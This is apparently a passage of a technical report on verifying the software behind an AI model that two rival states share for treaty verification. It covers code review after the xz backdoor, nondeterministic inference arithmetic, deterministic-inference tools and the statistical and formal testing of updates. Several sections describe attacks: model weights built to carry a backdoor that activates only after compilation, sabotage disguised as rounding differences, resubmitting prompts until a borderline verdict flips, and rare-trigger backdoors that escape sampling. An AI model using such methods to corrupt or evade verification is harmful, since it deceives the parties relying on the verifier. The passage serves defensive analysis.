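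*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes something similar for software in general, with review by several parties, provenance checks and a trial run in an isolated environment. It lists xz among the attacks that such a system would stop. The trial run might not have helped much with xz. Freund found that the backdoor appeared to detect some debugging tools and stayed inactive when certain settings differed from those of a normal server.

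The fourth step needs a reviewer from each state because the second reviewer on XZ Utils was the attacker. However, if state A planted the flaw, its reviewer may knowingly approve it, leaving only B's reviewer to stop it. Each state therefore needs enough people to read everything on its own, so the two cannot halve the work by dividing the files between them.

Provenance records are more useful for investigating a known attack than for warning of one. Once Freund had exposed Jia Tan, Collin could find all of that contributor's changes and reread them. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) uses the xz case to look for social and technical signs of an attack, such as sustained pressure on a maintainer followed by a transfer of control. Those signs could prompt a closer look, but Przymus and Durieux warn that honest newcomers often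 behave much the same way, and a maintainer who treats them all as suspects will lose volunteers.

Two states could avoid most of this problem by giving no weight to a contributor's reputation. Jia Tan's translations and polite answers earned trust that later shielded the malicious changes from scrutiny. If reviewers read a person's five-hundredth patch as closely as the first, an attacker gains much less from good behaviour. Przymus and Durieux similarly suggest crediting automated contributions to the tool instead of the person who ran it, so that nobody can build a reputation with a spelling checker or a language model.

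The reviewers also need protection from the kind of pressure Collin faced. They should have salaries, colleagues who can take over, and a rule that no change is accepted until it has been read, no matter who complains about the delay.

### How much reading is one release?

PyTorch 2.14 contained 2,995 commits and came out eight weeks after version 2.13. If a reviewer can read code closely for five hours a day, the 40 working days in that period allow 200 hours of review per person. The number of reviewers needed depends on how long an average commit takes to review.

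| Minutes per commit | Hours of reading per state | Reviewers per state |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 749 | 4 |
| 30 | 1,498 | 8 |
| 60 | 2,995 | 15 |

The times per commit are guesses, but Collin's work after the attack gives a rough comparison. He published his finished review notes on 29 May 2024, two months after Freund's warning. If the review covered about 690 commits, he reviewed eleven or twelve a day. At that rate, one person would need around 260 days for the PyTorch release, so each state would need about five people to finish in eight weeks. Collin had other work during those two months, which inflates the estimate, but he also knew the code better than anyone and had seen much of it before, which lowers it.

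With eight reviewers each, the two states would employ 16 people to keep up with one framework. That is less than half the staff of the centre that inspected Huawei's products, so a government can afford it. But those 16 people wouldn't cover the operating system, the compilers or the other dependencies, and experienced reviewers with security clearance are hard to find.

The delegates could reduce the amount of code they have to review in several ways. PyTorch supports training and many kinds of chip and model, while the joint model needs only the code that runs it on one family of GPUs. They could delete the rest and read only changes to what remains. They could also adopt one release in three or four and read the total difference between approved versions, which leaves out code added and later removed. To guard against Wheeler's pop-up attack, they would then have to make sure that no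 unread version had built any tool they use. Or they could write a small program that runs only this model, which would take more work at first but would change only when the two states wanted it to.

### Disguised flaws

Reviewers can read every line and still miss a well-disguised flaw, as two of Jia Tan's changes show. In 2021, before working on XZ Utils, the Jia Tan account changed libarchive, another compression project, to use a less secure function for printing text. According to an Ars Technica report quoted in *XZ Utils Backdoor*, nobody noticed at the time. Then in February 2024, Jia Tan added a small typo to a program that checks whether the computer supports Landlock, a Linux feature that limits what a program may do. The typo made the check always fail, so the protection stayed off. The record lists Collin as the person who entered that change, and Cox thinks Collin probably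 overlooked the typo.

Extra reviewers help less than one might expect. If each of B's reviewers has a 30% chance of spotting a certain flaw, and they work independently, there is about a 34% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) that three of them will all miss it. In practice the chance is higher, because a disguise that deceives one experienced programmer will often deceive the next.

Careful reading still limits what an attacker can do. The xz attacker put the main parts of the backdoor where reviewers rarely looked, which suggests that the attacker did not expect them to go unnoticed in readable code. A flaw that can pass for an honest mistake has to be small, and it usually gives the attacker less control. Only the holder of one private key could use the xz backdoor, whereas a weak printing function is open to anyone who finds a way to exploit it, including the other state.

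This is less reassuring for a treaty verifier than for a login server. An attacker who wants to control a server needs a lot of code, but one who wants the joint model to misjudge a few logs might need only a wrong comparison or a missing scaling value in the right place. The delegates could refuse changes that only make the numerical code faster. The ifunc patches entered XZ Utils as a speed improvement, and Anthropic's compiler fault also came from measures meant to save time. The joint model would run more slowly without such changes, but its reviewers would have fewer of the hardest changes to read.

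## Making the arithmetic give the same answer every time

Even if two states review every line of the joint model's software, build it separately and get matching hashes, the model may still give them different answers to the same prompt. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, because the order in which software adds rounded numbers can vary between runs or machines, and that order can change the sum.

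Deterministic inference removes these differences by running a model so that the same input always gives bit-for-bit the same output. Engineers want it mainly for debugging and for training models, and they have published several methods since 2025. Most of these work only while the hardware and software stay the same.

### Why the order of addition matters

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits of every result and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. The order makes a difference:

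(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000 + 4 = 1000

1000 + (4 + 4) = 1000 + 8 = 1010

In the first line, 1004 rounds down to 1000 twice, so both 4s are lost. In the second, the 4s first add up to 8, which is large enough to change the rounded result. The exact answer is 1008, which three significant digits cannot express, and the computer followed its rules both times.

AI chips round in the same way, but in binary. BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used for language models, keeps eight significant binary digits, or between two and three decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, the total is about 1.0078 if the two small numbers are added together first, and exactly 1 if each is added to the 1 in turn. FP32, a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits, gives the same total in both orders. But even in FP32,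 the order affects the total of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2.

Longer sums have more possible results. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab posted in September 2025, describes an experiment that added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The numbers should cancel to zero, but the experiment produced 102 different totals.

### From a last digit to a different report

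A language model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. Even under greedy decoding, where the software always picks the most probable token, the text can differ between runs. This is because each logit is the result of a very long calculation, and adding the numbers in a different order can shift it slightly.

The shift usually has no effect, because one token is much more probable than the rest. Yuan and colleagues show a case where it changed the chosen word. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The software wrote "know" the first time and "have" the second. From then on the two runs had different inputs, so their texts could diverge further. In a treaty verifier, the near-tie might be between "consistent" and "inconsistent".

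Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured how often such near-ties occur in 2.6 million tokens from three small models. For about 1% of tokens, the most probable choice was at most about 10% more probable than the second. For about one token in 10,000, it was at most 0.1% more probable. A long answer contains thousands of tokens, so it will probably include some near-ties.

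### What changes the order

Thinking Machines Lab found that results on a shared server vary mainly because the batch size changes. With a large batch, each of the GPU's cores can compute whole sums on its own, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial results. The order of addition therefore depends on how many other people are using the model. Engineers had often blamed the GPU's threads, which can finish in an unpredictable order, but when the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, it got identical results every time.

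The company prompted a large open model, Qwen3-235B, with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times under greedy decoding and got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. The model then gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in eight.

A state with access to the joint model could exploit this without changing the software. It could resubmit a borderline case at busy and quiet times, or send other requests alongside it, until it got the answer it wanted. Nobody is known to have done this, but the Feynman experiment suggests it could work when two answers are almost equally likely.

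Other parts of the set-up can also change the arithmetic:

- Kernel choice: the kernels that a library such as cuBLAS chooses from may each divide a sum differently. Some programs time several versions on the machine and keep the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues ran such a search on three GPU models, all three chose the same version for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating the search on one GPU changed the choice for one shape, because nearly equal versions swapped places in the timings.
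- Number of GPUs: when several GPUs share a model, they each compute part of a sum and then combine the parts. Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two.
- Type of GPU: NVIDIA's tensor cores, the units that multiply small blocks of numbers, round in ways that the company does not document and that differ between generations.
- Precision: a format with fewer digits rounds more coarsely, so a change of order has a larger effect.
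- Library version: an update can change any of these choices.

The prompt can also vary without anyone noticing. The standard template for Llama 3.2, one of the models Cooper and colleagues tested, inserts a date. In test runs that spanned two days, the change of date made up to 37.6% of the answers differ between GPUs when they would otherwise have agreed. The two delegations should therefore record the exact tokens that enter the model, including any text the software adds, before they look for a hardware fault.

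### How much the answers change

Yuan and colleagues ran four models under greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. Results varied most for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. For one of these, a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model run in BF16 on a set of competition maths problems, the standard deviation across the 12 set-ups was 9.15 percentage points for accuracy and averaged about 9,200 tokens for answer length. Both figures were zero in FP32.

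The accuracy figure looks worse than it is because the test had only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 maths problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only about one point, although over 90% of its answers diverged somewhere. Rounding differences therefore changed the wording of most answers but had little effect on the average score. A stable average would still do little to reassure a state if a treaty verifier gave two different verdicts on its data centre.

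Changing only the GPU can change the text a model produces. Cooper and colleagues ran identical software on three generations of NVIDIA GPU. In BF16, the text differed between at least two of the GPUs on 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and test.

### Remedies on one type of machine

The two states could avoid much of the problem by giving up some speed. If the joint model handles one request at a time, processes every prompt in the same way and keeps nothing from earlier requests, other users cannot affect the order of addition. This would leave the GPUs too underused for a commercial service, but probably not for a verifier that reads a few thousand logs a year.

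A busier system needs batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines Lab compiles one version of the kernel and uses it for every shape. Attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones, is harder because the sums grow with the text. An ordinary kernel might split 1,000 items into four pieces of 250 one time and into a different number of pieces another time. The company instead fixes the piece size, so 1,000 items always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

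With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. On a smaller model, a server normally took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers. It took 55 seconds with the first version of the kernels and 42 seconds, about 60% longer than normal, after an improvement to attention. Matrix multiplication alone lost about 20% of its speed.

Other systems try to recover the lost speed. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), a project called LLM-42 produces tokens quickly, then checks them and goes back if the check fails, so most of the slowdown falls on requests that need determinism. *CoRun* (2026) argues that full batch invariance is stronger than necessary and instead controls how the server schedules requests. Both were designed for busy servers, and a treaty verifier that handles few requests would gain little from the added complexity.

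### The deterministic modes available now

Two widely used open-source programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer deterministic modes. SGLang's mode builds on Thinking Machines Lab's work, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes its mode as still in beta. That mode runs on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware, and it combines results in a fixed order when several GPUs share a model.

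Huawei's Ascend chips have a separate version, also in beta. vLLM-Ascend's *Batch Invariance* warns that operators must switch off two time-saving features, reading long prompts in chunks and reusing stored results from earlier prompts, because the software does not do so automatically. An operator could leave one on deliberately and call it an oversight, so both states should check the settings as well as the binaries. Neither version makes an Ascend chip give the same results as an NVIDIA GPU.

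Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the vLLM and SGLang modes on one NVIDIA GPU. They compared logits, which can differ even when the text is the same. They varied the batch, the chunk size, whether the model computed a position while reading or writing, and whether it reused stored results. With the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, vLLM's logits matched in all 784 comparisons with each of two attention methods. SGLang's did so with one method, but with the other they matched in only 3 of the 384 comparisons between reading and writing.

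With the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, both programs had mismatches in every category. vLLM failed all 90 comparisons that changed the chunk size. Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list of tested models, and Qin and colleagues regard the mismatches as limits of the modes' scope, not necessarily as bugs. The two states would still need to test their own model, because a mode that works for one model may fail for another.

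Vosti, the team's own engine, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It comes with a machine-checked proof that requests with the same prompt and settings get the same logits, however the engine schedules them. The proof is about 65,000 lines long, compared with 14,000 for the engine, and it assumes that the kernel compiler and the GPU work correctly. In a simulated workload modelled on coding agents and document analysis, Vosti finished 1.14 to 2.2 times faster than vLLM's deterministic modes but more slowly than SGLang's.

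PyTorch has a setting that avoids operations known to vary. Yuan and colleagues warn that results can still differ with it on.

Each of these guarantees applies to one fixed installation. *BlockLock* (2026) expresses its guarantee as a contract that names the hardware, software, precision and other settings. The agreement between the two states could include a similar list.

### Why more digits are not enough

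Using higher precision is the simplest way to bring results from different GPUs closer together. According to Yuan and colleagues, running a model in FP32 takes twice the time and memory of BF16. Their LayerCast method stores the weights in BF16 but converts them to FP32 for each calculation, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32.

The delegates would have to check that the software really uses FP32. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, operations labelled FP32 often run in a shorter format called TF32. PyTorch has a switch to prevent this, but Cooper and colleagues point out that it has no effect on kernels written in Triton, a popular language for GPU programming.

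LayerCast greatly reduced the differences between GPUs but did not eliminate them. In five of the 12 combinations of model and test that Cooper and colleagues tried, up to 0.51% of problems still gave different texts. They explain that ten times more precision makes the rounding differences ten times smaller, which leaves about a tenth as many tokens close enough to change. Adding precision therefore reduces the number of these tokens but never brings it to zero.

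Their figures allow a rough estimate of the chance that a single answer differs between two GPUs. If a fraction p of tokens changes, the chance that an answer of L tokens diverges somewhere is 1 − (1 − p)^L. The typical difference they measured implies a p of about 0.3% in BF16 and about one in a million with LayerCast.

| Length of answer | Chance of divergence in BF16 | Chance with LayerCast |
|---|---|---|
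| 200 tokens | 47% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 tokens | 96% | 0.09% |
| 10,000 tokens | Almost certain | 0.9% |

Even with LayerCast, if a verifier wrote 10,000 reports of 1,000 tokens each, about nine would differ between the two GPUs. Experts could investigate that few, but any one of them could start a dispute.

### Fixing the order on different chips

To make different chips agree exactly, software has to perform the same operations in the same order on all of them. ReproFuse, a system by Cooper and colleagues, does this for the matrix multiplications that make up most of a model's computation. It avoids tensor cores and uses the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units, which follow a published standard that specifies every bit of the result. It does not choose kernels by timing them. When it splits a sum, it chooses the pieces based only on the sum's length and always adds the partial results in the same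 order.

The matrix multiplications were identical on all three generations of GPU. Whole texts agreed in every test except for one problem, in which a single token out of 381,426 changed. The attention kernel, which ReproFuse does not modify, caused the difference. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast. Without tensor cores, it ran faster on the L40S than on the H100 for most layers, although the H100 is normally the more powerful AI chip. If the two states adopted a method like this, they might not need the newest GPUs, which are the most likely to face export restrictions.

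RepOps, a library from the company Gensyn, uses a similar method for all the operations a model needs. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes how it multiplies matrices. Each number in the result is a sum of products. The GPU may compute different numbers at the same time, but RepOps adds the products within each sum one by one, from first to last. Microsoft's RepDL library took the same approach in 2023, and Arun and colleagues believe it was the first open-source library to do so.

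They measured the slowdown relative to PyTorch, with both running in FP32. A one-billion-parameter Llama model took 58% longer on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 218% longer on the older and smaller T4. An eight-billion-parameter model took 98% longer on an A100 with more memory. That version ran on one GPU at a time, and they tested its speed only on NVIDIA hardware.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) report in *OPEN-1B* that RepOps now produces identical bits on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs and the two main families of ordinary processors, x86 and ARM. This required more than fixing the order of addition. Some chips compute a × b + c with one rounding and others with two, so RepOps always uses two. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes the other chips do the same. Each maker's random-number generator also gives a different sequence from the same starting value,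 which would matter if the joint model chose its tokens partly at random. RepOps therefore computes each random number directly from the starting value and the number's position in the sequence.

In general, every machine has to imitate the least capable one. The result is several times slower than standard PyTorch.

Adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order, because nothing is rounded as long as the total fits in the space provided. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes an engine that runs language models using whole numbers and gets the same hash of the logits on ARM and x86 processors. The paper compares the engine's speed only with that of its own slow reference version, so it is unclear how fast the engine is compared with ordinary software. Converting a model's weights to whole numbers also changes them slightly, so the two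 states would have to approve the converted model as a new one, with its own hash and tests.

| Remedy | Where the results match | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | One type of machine with fixed software | About 60% more time in an early version |
| FP32 or LayerCast | Usually, but not always, across NVIDIA generations | FP32: twice the time and memory of BF16 |
| ReproFuse | Three NVIDIA generations, apart from rare differences in attention | Less time than LayerCast, but no use of tensor cores |
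| RepOps | NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, x86 and ARM processors | 58–218% more time in 2025; several times slower in the newer version |
| Whole-number arithmetic | x86 and ARM processors | No comparison with ordinary software |

Most of these measurements come from small models on a single GPU. A large joint model would need several GPUs, and the states would probably also have to fix how many are used. Qin and colleagues note that getting identical results on different numbers of GPUs requires further constraints.

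If both states use the same type of GPU, batch-invariant kernels or a strict one-request rule should be enough. If they insist on chips from different makers, which would give them a stronger check on the hardware, RepOps is the closest to a ready solution. It has not yet been shown to work on Huawei's chips, which one of the states might well want to use.

### Why the states should settle this first

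Without deterministic inference, a saboteur could disguise deliberate changes to the model's output as rounding differences. In the models that Cooper and colleagues measured, a typical BF16 difference between GPUs was large enough to change the chosen token at roughly four to eleven places in a 1,000-token answer, if it shifted the logits in the right direction. Ordinary rounding shifts them at random, but a saboteur could use shifts of the same size to choose the word at each of those places while keeping every logit within the normal range. Any tolerance that the two states allowed for harmless differences would also allow sabotage of the same size.

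Rounding differences can also look like sabotage. A state that wanted to discredit the joint model could run it on two types of GPU in BF16, collect hundreds of conflicting reports and present them as proof of tampering. The other state would have trouble showing that the differences were harmless.

If the arithmetic is exactly reproducible, any difference between two runs means that someone has changed the input, the software or the settings, or that the hardware has failed. The two states should compare hashes of the logits at every token, because the texts can match even when the logits differ. With LayerCast, the texts nearly always matched across GPUs, but the gap between the top two logits was identical for at most 4% of tokens.

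Exact arithmetic also lets two parties find where a difference began. Arun and colleagues built RepOps for this purpose. In their procedure, parties who disagree about a result compare hashes of the intermediate steps until they find the first operation on which they differ, and a referee repeats only that operation. Rival states may have no referee they both accept, but each could repeat a single multiplication on almost any computer. Some bugs would also be easier to study. The compiler fault at Anthropic was hard to reproduce partly because it depended on batch size, which a deterministic system would hold fixed.

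Identical answers can still be wrong. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that always returned zeros would be deterministic. A backdoor in the shared software would produce the same false verdict in both states, with matching hashes. Deterministic inference therefore can't replace the checks on the compiler and the source code.

Reproducible arithmetic could make some updates easier to judge. If the states fix the order of addition in their own kernels, a new version of the framework or driver should leave every bit of the model's output unchanged, and they can confirm this by rerunning old prompts. But a new model compiler may rearrange the operations, and a faster kernel may add the numbers in a different order. The output hashes will then differ even if nobody has tampered with the update, and the states will have to find out whether the model still behaves as it did before.

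## Testing whether an update has changed the model's behaviour

When an update changes the output hashes, the two states first have to agree on what counts as the model behaving as it did before. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) defines three standards for comparing a model before and after a model compiler processes it. Delegates can apply the same standards to an old and a new version of the whole software stack. In the table, M(x) is the old version's scores for the possible answers to input x, and C(x) is the new version's scores.

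| Standard | What it requires | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic equivalence | M(x) = C(x) for every possible input | Proof |
| Decision equivalence | M(x) and C(x) have the same top-scoring answer for every possible input | Proof |
| Observable decision equivalence | M(x) and C(x) have the same top-scoring answer for every input tested | Tests on a sample of inputs |

Tests can establish only observable decision equivalence, because there are too many possible inputs to try them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Comparing hashes of the logits is a stricter test because every score must match, but it also covers only the prompts the delegates run.

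The delegates also have to choose what counts as a decision. The joint model could end each report with a verdict from a fixed list, such as "consistent", "inconsistent" or "unclear", and the delegates could compare those verdicts. This would be more useful than comparing whole texts, which would produce thousands of false alarms whenever an update changed the rounding.

### Tiny deviations, flipped predictions

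Chen and colleagues, most of them at Columbia University, measured how well unmodified compilers meet these standards. They compiled three image classifiers with PyTorch's compiler, TVM and ONNX Runtime, on both an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU, which made 18 combinations. In each one, they gave the same 100 randomly chosen images to the original and the compiled model. The two models' scores differed slightly in every combination, and the largest difference ranged from about a trillionth to a millionth, so no compiler achieved semantic equivalence. However, the two models agreed on the category of every image.

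These deviations come from ordinary optimisation. In one small example, TVM replaced ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0 with 0.1x + 0.2. The formulas are mathematically the same, but the computer rounds at different points in each.

To search for disagreements, the researchers then compiled 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, without changing them. One had more than 220 million downloads. Starting from ordinary photographs, they adjusted each image until the original model's top two scores were nearly equal, because even a tiny deviation can then reverse their order. In 31 of the 100 models, they found images whose predicted category changed after compilation. They could replace part of such an image with random values and the category still changed at least 80% of the time.

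They also built models that misbehaved only after being compiled. Before compilation, a secret pattern in the input had no effect on these models, and four backdoor detectors found nothing unusual. After compilation with an unmodified compiler, the pattern controlled the prediction in more than 96% of cases, while the original and compiled models still agreed on at least 99.9% of ordinary inputs. One model misbehaved with PyTorch's compiler on a GPU but not in the other five set-ups tested. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) had already shown that a tampered compiler can put a backdoor into a clean model, and that tests of the model's inputs and outputs will almost certainly miss it.

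The study is limited evidence about a treaty verifier. The models were all image classifiers, apart from a few small text classifiers that the researchers built, and the researchers found the flips in the downloaded models by deliberately searching for them. The study does not show how often a large language model would change its verdict on an ordinary log.

The models that misbehaved after compilation are more worrying for two rival states, because the attack is built into the weights from the start and needs no malicious code in the compiler. A state that trained the joint model could in principle prepare weights that behave well on the approved software and badly after a particular update, though it would have to know in advance how the updated compiler would round numbers. The delegates should therefore test the compiled model that will run, and test it again after every change of compiler.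 Fixing the order of every operation would be a stronger defence, because the attack depends on the compiler changing the rounding.

### Compiler bugs that give no warning

Model compilers also have ordinary bugs, many of which produce a wrong answer without an error message. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked at 296 problems that PyTorch's developers had marked as high priority over one year. In 57 of them, or 19%, torch.compile had made a model give incorrect results. One such bug stopped OLMo, a large language model, from training properly.

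They then tried five automatic testing tools on 77 known bugs of this type. Together the tools found 26, but they missed all 15 bugs in the stage where the compiler works out which operations a model contains. One reason is that the tools run the compiled model once and compare the result with the original's, and four of the 15 bugs needed a different kind of test. One of these four showed up only when someone ran the compiled model on several different inputs and noticed that the outputs were suspiciously alike. Other bugs in the wider collection appeared only with extreme values or unusual settings.

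A different chip comes with a different compiler, which has its own bugs. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes tests on 77,291 models that gave consistent results on every platform before compilation. After compilation, about 1.1% gave inconsistent results on Apple's Mac and Huawei platforms, mostly with large numerical differences that suggested errors in the vendors' compilers. If one state insists on Huawei chips, the delegates will probably have more genuine compiler faults to sort through.

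### Three faults at Anthropic

The compiler fault that Anthropic described in September 2025 was one of three that overlapped that August and September. All three came from changes to the software or configuration around the models. They show that a company can miss such faults for weeks even when it has strong reasons to notice them.

The earliest fault began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went by mistake to servers set up for a coming version that could read much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its servers made this error far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misdirected during this period. If a user's first request went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to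 go there too, so some people got consistently worse answers while others noticed nothing.

On 25 August, a wrong setting on Anthropic's TPU servers began giving high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and some programs contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the setting on 2 September. The compiler fault appeared in the same week.

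Before releasing changes, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, checked some answers by hand and tried the change on a small group of users. The benchmarks gave noisy results. Users had been complaining since early August, but at first their reports looked like the usual variation in feedback. The symptoms also differed from platform to platform, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately linked them to that day's change to the servers.

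If the joint model runs deterministically, two delegations could use a simpler and better method. They could store the old version's answers and compare each one with the new version's, instead of relying on an average score. If a fault changed the answers to a random 0.8% of prompts, a set of 300 stored prompts would have about a 91% chance of including at least one changed answer. Anthropic could not easily have used this method because its service picks tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can correctly produce different texts.

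The delegates would also have to send the test prompts by the same route as real requests, because a test sent straight to the correct server would have missed the routing fault. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users, and it has developed evaluations that better distinguish working installations from broken ones.

### How much 30,000 unchanged answers prove

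A clean test result can seem more convincing than it is. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a compiled model that changes its answer on 1% of inputs. The chance that a test of 100 random inputs includes none of these is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

The same calculation gives the highest rate of change that is still plausible after a test finds no changes. If an update changes a share p of answers, the chance of seeing no change in n random prompts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n for large n. With 30,000 prompts, p is about 1 in 10,000. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no change would be below 5%.

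| Prompts tested, with no changes | Upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence | Changed answers this still allows in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

If each prompt takes 20 seconds, one machine can run 30,000 prompts in a week. Running three million would take nearly two years on one machine, or a week on 100 machines. The smaller test may be enough for honest errors, because if a verifier reads 3,000 logs a year, an error that affects 1 in 10,000 logs would change at most about one verdict every three years.

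However, this limit applies only to logs like those in the test, most of which will probably describe no violation. If 1% of the logs describe a violation, a random sample of 30,000 contains only about 300 violations, and 300 unchanged verdicts only show that the rate of change among violations is below about 1 in 100. Since the main danger is that the model starts to pass violations, the delegates should test violations separately, with a large sample of their own. They would have to write most of these logs themselves. Thousands of near-copies of one log would not help, because the calculation assumes that the logs are independent.

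The delegates should also fix the number of prompts before testing starts. Otherwise a state that wants the update could stop while the results look good, and a state that opposes it could continue until an answer changes. If one answer changes and the delegates still want to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 do, they need about 47,000 prompts in total, and the plan should provide for that larger test beforehand.

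This arithmetic doesn't help detect a backdoor with a rare trigger. Suppose a backdoor responds to one string of ten random letters. There are about 141 trillion such strings, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take around 4,500 years. A random sample of real logs will almost certainly not contain that string, so the test will come back clean even if the backdoor exists. The states have to rely on their checks of the compiler, the source code and the builds to keep such a backdoor out.

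### Testing close to the line

Random prompts are also a slow way to find small numerical faults, because most answers are too clear-cut for a small fault to change. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested this on a compiled image classifier by changing the weights of one layer by a set percentage, to imitate a compiler that computes a constant slightly wrong. They then compared the altered copy with the original on 1,000 ordinary images and on many noisy versions of 30 images, with about as much noise as the model could tolerate before its answers became unreliable.

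| Size of the fault | Ordinary predictions changed, out of 1,000 | Noisy images on which only the compiled copy changed its answer | Result for the 30 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.5 in 10,000 | 30 accepted |
| 2% | 0 | 3.8 in 10,000 | 26 accepted, 4 inconclusive |
| 20% | 1 | 21 in 10,000 | 9 accepted, 5 inconclusive, 16 rejected |
| 120% | 18 | 380 in 10,000 | 7 accepted, 23 rejected |

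The 20% fault changed one prediction in 1,000 on ordinary images but raised the rate of disagreement on noisy images more than eightfold. The correct compiled copy also sometimes disagreed with the original, so delegates who test inputs near the decision boundary will find changed predictions after almost any update that alters the arithmetic. To judge whether there are too many changes, they need to know how many a harmless update would cause. They could measure this by running the old version with a different but correct order of addition.

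The accept-or-reject rule in the table could be useful to two states because it allows for uncertainty. The testers choose a threshold, a margin above it and an acceptable risk of error. They accept an installation if the evidence shows a rate of disagreement at or below the threshold, and reject it if the evidence shows a rate above the threshold plus the margin. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. Testers can stop as soon as the result is clear, because the calculation accounts for the extra risk of error that normally comes from checking the evidence repeatedly.

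Li, Zhang and colleagues ran a larger trial on correctly working compilers. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, they accepted 817 of 840 cases, rejected four and left 19 undecided. A typical case took about 13,000 comparisons. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the hardest set of cases averaged about two million comparisons each. Running that many is practical for small image classifiers, but not for a large language model that takes 20 seconds to write a report. The delegates could shorten the test by reading the model's scores for each possible verdict instead of generating the full report every time.

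They would also need many different starting cases. One real bug in TensorRT, NVIDIA's model compiler, changed 1,942 of 10,000 ordinary predictions in a test model. The researchers checked the neighbourhoods of 30 images. They rejected 21, got no clear result for six, and accepted three because the bug did not affect images near them. A joint model might have a similar fault that affects only logs of a certain length or from a certain type of chip.

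### What formal proof can add

A mathematical proof can cover every input, including those with a trigger that nobody would guess. Researchers cannot yet prove a whole model compiler correct, but they have built tools that check individual steps.

A translation validation tool tries to prove that a program does the same thing before and after a compiler step. It checks each result, so the compiler itself need not be proven correct. Chen and colleagues discuss such a tool for MLIR, a toolkit that many model compilers use. The tool covers a limited set of well-known steps and looks mainly for logical errors. It could not rule out the flips they found, because those came from rounding rather than logical errors. A proof that treated all numbers as exact would also accept the change from ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0 to 0.1x + 0.2.

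Other tools check the rules that a compiler uses to rewrite a model. *TensorRight* (2025) automates proofs that these rules are correct, and according to Li, Zhang and colleagues, it can prove a rule for arrays of numbers of any size. This matters because several of the cuBLAS faults appeared only with certain matrix shapes, which tests might not include.

Recent work also covers GPU kernels. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025) and *Racer* (2026) are about checking whether two kernels compute the same result, and *SentryWard* (2026) is about verifying kernels that give different groups of threads different jobs. These kernels are prone to timing errors, which tests may miss because the errors do not occur on every run. *SentryWard* also cites TensorLean, a framework for verifying kernels written in PTX. A proof about PTX does not cover the final translation to machine code, which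 NVIDIA's closed software performs.

A state might distrust the checking tool itself. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the work on *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, so a rival of the United States might not accept that tool's result without a proof that two kernels match. This is less of a problem if a tool outputs a step-by-step proof, which each state can check with a small program of its own.

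For now, proof would be most useful for open kernels and rewriting rules that the two states keep for years. It could rule out logical errors such as a missing scaling value or a deleted copy. It would work better if the states fixed the order of the arithmetic, because a tool could then check that the operations before and after each step are identical, without a rounding allowance.

### A test protocol for two states

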